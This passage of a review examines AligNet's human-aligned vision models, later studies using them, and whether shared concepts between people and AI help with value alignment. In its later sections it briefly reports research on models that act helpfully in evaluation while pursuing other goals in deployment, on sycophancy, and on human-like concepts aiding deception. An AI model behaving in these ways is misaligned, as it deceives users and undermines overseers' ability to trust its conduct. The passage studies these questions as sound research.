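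Neither the preprint nor the main text in *Nature* reports a calibration error, even though both name overconfidence as a weakness that better alignment might address. To test calibration, the researchers would have to compare confidence with accuracy on a task such as ImageNet classification, before and after AligNet training. The odd-one-out task can't replace this test, because it has no correct answer apart from what people choose.

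### Later tests of the released models

The team released its trained models, and two studies from 2026 have used them. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) looked for features of image representations that recur across 162 models. They also compared nine models before and after AligNet training. After training, the models better predicted human odd-one-out choices on THINGS and neuron activity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex, a brain region involved in recognizing objects. Eight of the nine also shared more of their structure with other vision models than before.

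The macaque result is more informative, since the AligNet teacher was trained on THINGS choices. The study is only partly independent because its first author, Florian Mahner, belongs to the machine learning group at Technische Universität Berlin, as do several AligNet authors.

*Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026), which shares six authors with the AligNet paper, tested the original and aligned versions of DINOv2, SigLIP and ViT on human judgments that depend on context. In one example, three images show a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A model that ignores context groups the canoe and the cart as vehicles and picks the dog as the odd one out. When people judge the same images alongside a picture of a deer, they pick the canoe.

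Born and colleagues added a component that adjusts similarities based on the context image, which improved accuracy by up to 15 percent over a version without it. Both the original and the aligned models benefited, so AligNet's fixed similarities had left out part of how people compare things. Like Mahner and colleagues, they did not test few-shot learning, distribution shift or calibration.

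## What other research finds, and whether it bears on AI safety

Other studies do not support a general rule that vision models perform better when they are more like people. The relationship depends on which human judgments researchers use and how they define performance. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) compared models with human ratings of distorted photographs. Larger models, longer training and stronger data augmentation usually raise classification accuracy, but all three lowered agreement with people. In *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization* (2026), by contrast, models that performed better had representations that more closely resembled brain scans of people looking at the same natural images.

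Both can be true. A good classifier should ignore blur and noise that people readily notice, so it may agree with people less about distortions and more about what a picture shows.

The kind of human judgment used for training also affects the results. NIGHTS is a dataset of 20,000 triplets of computer-generated images with roughly the same content but different poses, layouts, colours or numbers of objects. Fine-tuning DINO, CLIP and similar models on people's choices in NIGHTS improves object counting in 35 of 36 comparisons and depth estimation in 27 of 36. It also helps models outline objects and find the same item of clothing in another photograph. But it mostly lowers accuracy at classifying ordinary photographs, and results on specialized images, such as medical and satellite pictures, are mixed. Fine-tuning on THINGS makes counting and clothing retrieval worse. Models seem to learn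 appearance and layout from NIGHTS and broad categories from THINGS.

The link between human likeness and resistance to deliberate attacks is also loose. Across 118 models and 106 benchmarks, *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* found only a weak correlation between average alignment and robustness, though some individual benchmarks predicted robustness well, especially those that measure how much a model relies on texture or shape. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* tested whether robust models judge as people do, using 17 more classifiers that rank among the most robust available. They agreed with people on 61 to 73 percent of judgments, while the highest possible agreement, given how consistent people's judgments are, was 86 to 88 percent. The more robust classifiers were no closer to people than the rest.

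### Human-like representations without human similarity judgments

Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, trained networks to sort ImageNet photographs into very few classes. To make the classes, they took another model's representations, found the directions along which the photographs varied most, and split the photographs at the median along each one, so three splits give 2³ = 8 classes.

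A network trained from scratch on eight such coarse classes matched the THINGS judgments better than every pretrained model in the comparison, including CLIP and DINOv3. Coarse training on about 10,000 photographs, 1 percent of ImageNet, still beat ordinary 1,000-class training on the full set. Training on eight handmade classes, which combined natural or artificial, large or small, and indoor or outdoor, also beat 1,000-class training. Networks trained on classes based on raw pixels matched brain recordings poorly.

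These results support the AligNet team's view that ordinary training neglects broad categories. They also suggest that a model can learn those categories without millions of human similarity judgments, although the handmade classes and CLIP's training captions contain human knowledge of another kind.

These results are also a reason for caution about alignment scores. A network that has learned only eight classes can score very well on THINGS, yet Mehta and Bonner acknowledge that recognizing things in detail takes much more learning. They measured how closely the networks resembled people and brains, but did not test few-shot learning or distribution shift.

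### What people and models respond to

A single alignment score does not show why a model agrees with people. To find out, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, treated VGG-16, an older image classifier, like a participant and generated its answers to 20 million odd-one-out triplets. They then used VICE, the method behind AligNet's soft targets, to reduce the human choices in THINGS to 68 properties and the network's choices to 70.

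Raters labelled each property as semantic (for example, related to food), visual (round, green), mixed or unclear. Semantic properties dominated the human list, while visual and mixed ones were much more common in VGG-16 and four other networks. CLIP showed this visual bias too, but less strongly.

Even properties that seemed to match differed in detail. The network's "animal" property was weak for some pictures of animals and strong for some pictures of cages and mesh. In a sizable fraction of triplets, the network and people made the same choice for different reasons. These choices count as full agreement in odd-one-out accuracy, but the network may choose differently from people when a picture shows an empty cage.

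The 2026 study by Mahner and colleagues extended this kind of analysis to 162 models. It described each model by 50 dimensions and measured how consistently each dimension recurred in the other models. People found only 4 percent of the widely shared dimensions uninterpretable, compared with 78 percent of those that appeared in only a few models. The widely shared dimensions mostly reflected what an object is. Models with more widely shared dimensions predicted human odd-one-out choices better, with a correlation of 0.76.

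Models that have more in common with one another also have more in common with people, but they are no better at ImageNet classification (the correlation between this sharing and accuracy was −0.04). This fits the near-zero correlation that Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues found in 2022. Human likeness is not a by-product of being good at ImageNet, though it may still help with other tasks.

### What the AligNet authors say about safety

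Safety is a small part of *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, whose keywords in *Nature* are "Computational science" and "Human behaviour". In the discussion, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues note that the wide use of AI has raised concerns about trustworthiness and safety. They say it is increasingly important to learn why systems sometimes fail and how to reduce those failures. They call alignment with human judgments "a viable path" to improving vision models, and suggest that their approach may also help with the broader problem of making AI human-aligned.

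The first of these claims is about reliability. A delivery robot that fails to recognize an unusual wheelchair is dangerous whatever its goals are, and a vision model that handles unfamiliar examples better would make it safer. How much AligNet would help depends on its results under distribution shift, and the broader suggestion needs separate evidence.

The researchers also acknowledge that their models do not account for context, which Born and colleagues have since worked on, or for more complex relations among images. They add that human representations may differ between individuals and cultures, and that human judgment is full of flaws and contradictions, so "perfect alignment to human performance may not always be desirable". They propose that future work look for ways to learn from human knowledge without copying human mistakes.

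Differences between groups are a problem for AligNet because its teacher learns one set of probabilities from all 12,340 THINGS participants. Suppose nine in ten people in one country would pick the first image in a triplet, and nine in ten in another country would pick the second. With equal numbers from each country, the teacher would learn a roughly even split and treat the triplet as hard, even though few people found it difficult.

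The paper also suggests that language models may have similar gaps in their broad structure. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) applied a related idea to models that handle both images and text, using dimensions derived from human behaviour. The aligned models improved on MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions with images, but that paper describes the effect on general abilities as a trade-off.

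Human-like representations might also make models easier for people to inspect. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compared six vision models and found that interpretability was unrelated to performance on other tasks. Interpretability seemed to depend on whether a model organized images into the same broad categories as people, and much less on whether it matched their perception of fine detail. AligNet changes a model's broad categories most, so easier inspection is a plausible benefit, though six models are too few to establish it.

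### The case that shared concepts help with values

An AligNet model does not act, so value alignment hardly applies to it. The argument for its relevance to AI safety is that systems that do act may need representational alignment to achieve value alignment.

*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues that people and AI systems must align the concepts they use to understand the world before anyone can try to align their values. An earlier paper, *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), develops a version of this argument for inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers what people want from what they do.

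Their example is Alice, who wants a coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The only way to the bakery is through an unlocked building, but Alice doesn't know that it is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. A program that assumes she knows the whole map will conclude that she prefers fast food. Rane and colleagues' alternative is to infer her preference and her understanding of the map together:

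P(preference, map | route) ∝ P(route | preference, map) × P(preference, map)

Suppose that Alice is equally likely to prefer the bakery or the restaurant, that she goes to her favourite 95 percent of the time if she knows about the building, and that she always goes to the restaurant if she doesn't (these numbers are invented). After she visits the restaurant once, a program that assumes she knows gives only a 5 percent chance that she prefers the bakery. A program that allows a 50 percent chance that she doesn't know gives 35 percent. This estimate still favours the wrong answer, but much less strongly, and later evidence can correct it more easily.

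Rane and colleagues tested both approaches on simulated walkers in small mazes with shortcuts that some of the walkers did not recognize. In the hardest case, the walker could reach the preferred goal in only one of three mazes. The standard method confidently inferred the wrong preference, while the joint method inferred the right one. The researchers also showed the routes to 100 people, whose conclusions were much closer to the joint method's.

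They derived a limit on how much the mistake can cost as well:

difference in performance ≤ γR / (1 − γ)² × d

R is the largest reward available in one step, γ is the weight on each later step relative to the one before, and d is the largest gap between the real map's predictions and those of the person's map. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the largest possible total reward is 10. If d is 0.1, which could mean the person misjudges one outcome's probability by five percentage points, the limit is 9. A small misunderstanding could therefore lose most of the total reward in the worst case, though the formula does not show how much is usually lost.

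This is good evidence that a program must take people's concepts into account to infer what they want. It is weaker evidence for AligNet's approach, because the joint method works by having the program keep its own full map while allowing for the possibility that Alice's is different. AligNet instead changes a model's own representations to be more like people's, including any mistakes that people share.

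Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested the connection more directly, using text instead of images. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as "Pick up illegal items at the post office", and asked people to rate how moral each action was, from 0 to 100, and how similar the actions were to one another. They then built simple learning agents, each with a fixed measure of similarity between actions taken from one of 16 embedding models or four GPT models.

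In the first phase, an agent learned from 25 of the actions. At each of 1,000 steps, it chose one action from a set of ten and received that action's human morality score, with some random noise, as its reward. In the second phase, it chose among the other 25 actions without further learning.

Agents with more human-like similarities earned higher scores in both phases and chose fewer actions that people had rated below 50. The pattern held for most of the ten human values the team tested, including honesty and fairness. The exception was the difficulty of an action, for which human-like similarities gave no significant advantage on new actions. The researchers also ran more than 2,300 simulations in which they corrupted an agent's similarities by varying amounts. Beyond a certain level of corruption, the agent did worse than one that ignored similarity.

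The mathematics shows why similarity matters. An agent's estimates for new actions are

ŷ = K*ᵀ K⁻¹ y

where y holds the scores of the actions it has tried, K holds the similarities among them, and K* holds their similarities to the new ones. With a single known action, this becomes the known score multiplied by its similarity to the new action (on a scale where an action's similarity to itself is 1). Suppose people rate stealing candy 40 points below neutral and give it a similarity of 0.8 to stealing a bicycle. An agent that shares this similarity will estimate the bicycle theft at −32 after one penalty for the candy. An agent with a similarity of 0.1 will estimate it at −4, and may well have to steal the bicycle to find out.

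I think this is the best evidence that representational alignment can help with values, but the test was small. All the actions came from one category of an existing ethics dataset, the raters were English-speaking internet users in the United States, and Wynn and colleagues warn against using their data to certify that a model is safe or moral.

### The case that shared concepts leave aims open

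Wynn and colleagues call representational alignment "helpful (although not sufficient)" for value alignment, and their formula shows why it can't be sufficient. The scores, y, come from outside the agent. If someone reversed the sign of every score, the agent would get the highest scores for actions people condemn, and all its estimates would reverse too. The agent with the most human-like similarities would then be the quickest to learn which actions people find most harmful, and would choose them.

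The team did not run that experiment, but it did run a control in which the reward was the number of characters in each description. Similarities based on length now worked better than human-like ones. The reward determined what the agents tried to do, while their representations affected how easily they learned to do it, so two agents could have the same representations and still pursue different goals.

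A system with human-like concepts might also be better at misleading people. Knowing what people will notice and which things they are likely to confuse makes it easier to deceive them, and human similarity judgments contain some of that information. This inference is reasonable, but none of these experiments measured deception.

There is more direct evidence that models can behave helpfully without having good aims. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3*, cite research in which models learned to behave helpfully during evaluation while pursuing other objectives in deployment, and standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. They also cite evidence that models trained to predict human preferences favour sycophantic answers, which tell users what they want to hear. This is a concrete example of models copying human flaws, which Greff and co-authors worry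 about in their work on AligNet.

### From similar images to safe conduct

Shah and colleagues also looked for a connection between how human-like a model's vision is and how it behaves. They measured how well the image representations of 12 vision-language models, with up to 10 billion parameters, predicted brain scans of eight people. They also used 76,800 two-turn prompts to see how often each model gave up a correct answer about an image when the user insisted it was wrong.

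Overall similarity to the brain did not correlate significantly with this sycophancy (r = −0.255, p = 0.424). The researchers emphasize a stronger correlation, −0.441, for the early visual cortex, which handles simple features such as edges. Its confidence interval (−0.740 to −0.031) just excludes zero, but an ordinary significance test with 12 models gives p ≈ 0.15. When they compared six brain regions with five kinds of pressure, only one of the 30 correlations was significant, and chance alone would produce one or two.

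Even if the result holds up, it offers little support for AligNet. The relationship was absent in the brain regions that respond to categories such as faces and places, and AligNet mostly changes how a model represents categories. The 12 models also differed in many other ways that could affect sycophancy.

*Representation Alignment Is Only as Good as the Teacher's Behavioral Structure* (2026) tested how aligning representations affects the actions, though not the values, of models that control robots from images and instructions. During fine-tuning, the researchers pulled the models' image representations towards those of a separate vision model, the teacher. With DINOv2 as the teacher, OpenVLA-OFT improved but π0.5 got worse. By the paper's measure, π0.5's representations were already better suited to action than DINOv2's. The teachers were ordinary vision models that had not been fitted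 to human judgments, so the study does not test whether human-like representations help. But it does show that aligning an agent's representations with ones that work well for recognizing images can make the agent worse at acting.

A direct test would be to build two otherwise identical agents, one on an AligNet model and one on its UnaligNet counterpart, and teach both from the same human ratings of actions shown in pictures. If human-like image similarities help an agent learn values, the AligNet agent should take fewer harmful actions while it learns. Repeating the test with the ratings reversed would show whether the same similarities also help an agent learn to do harm faster.
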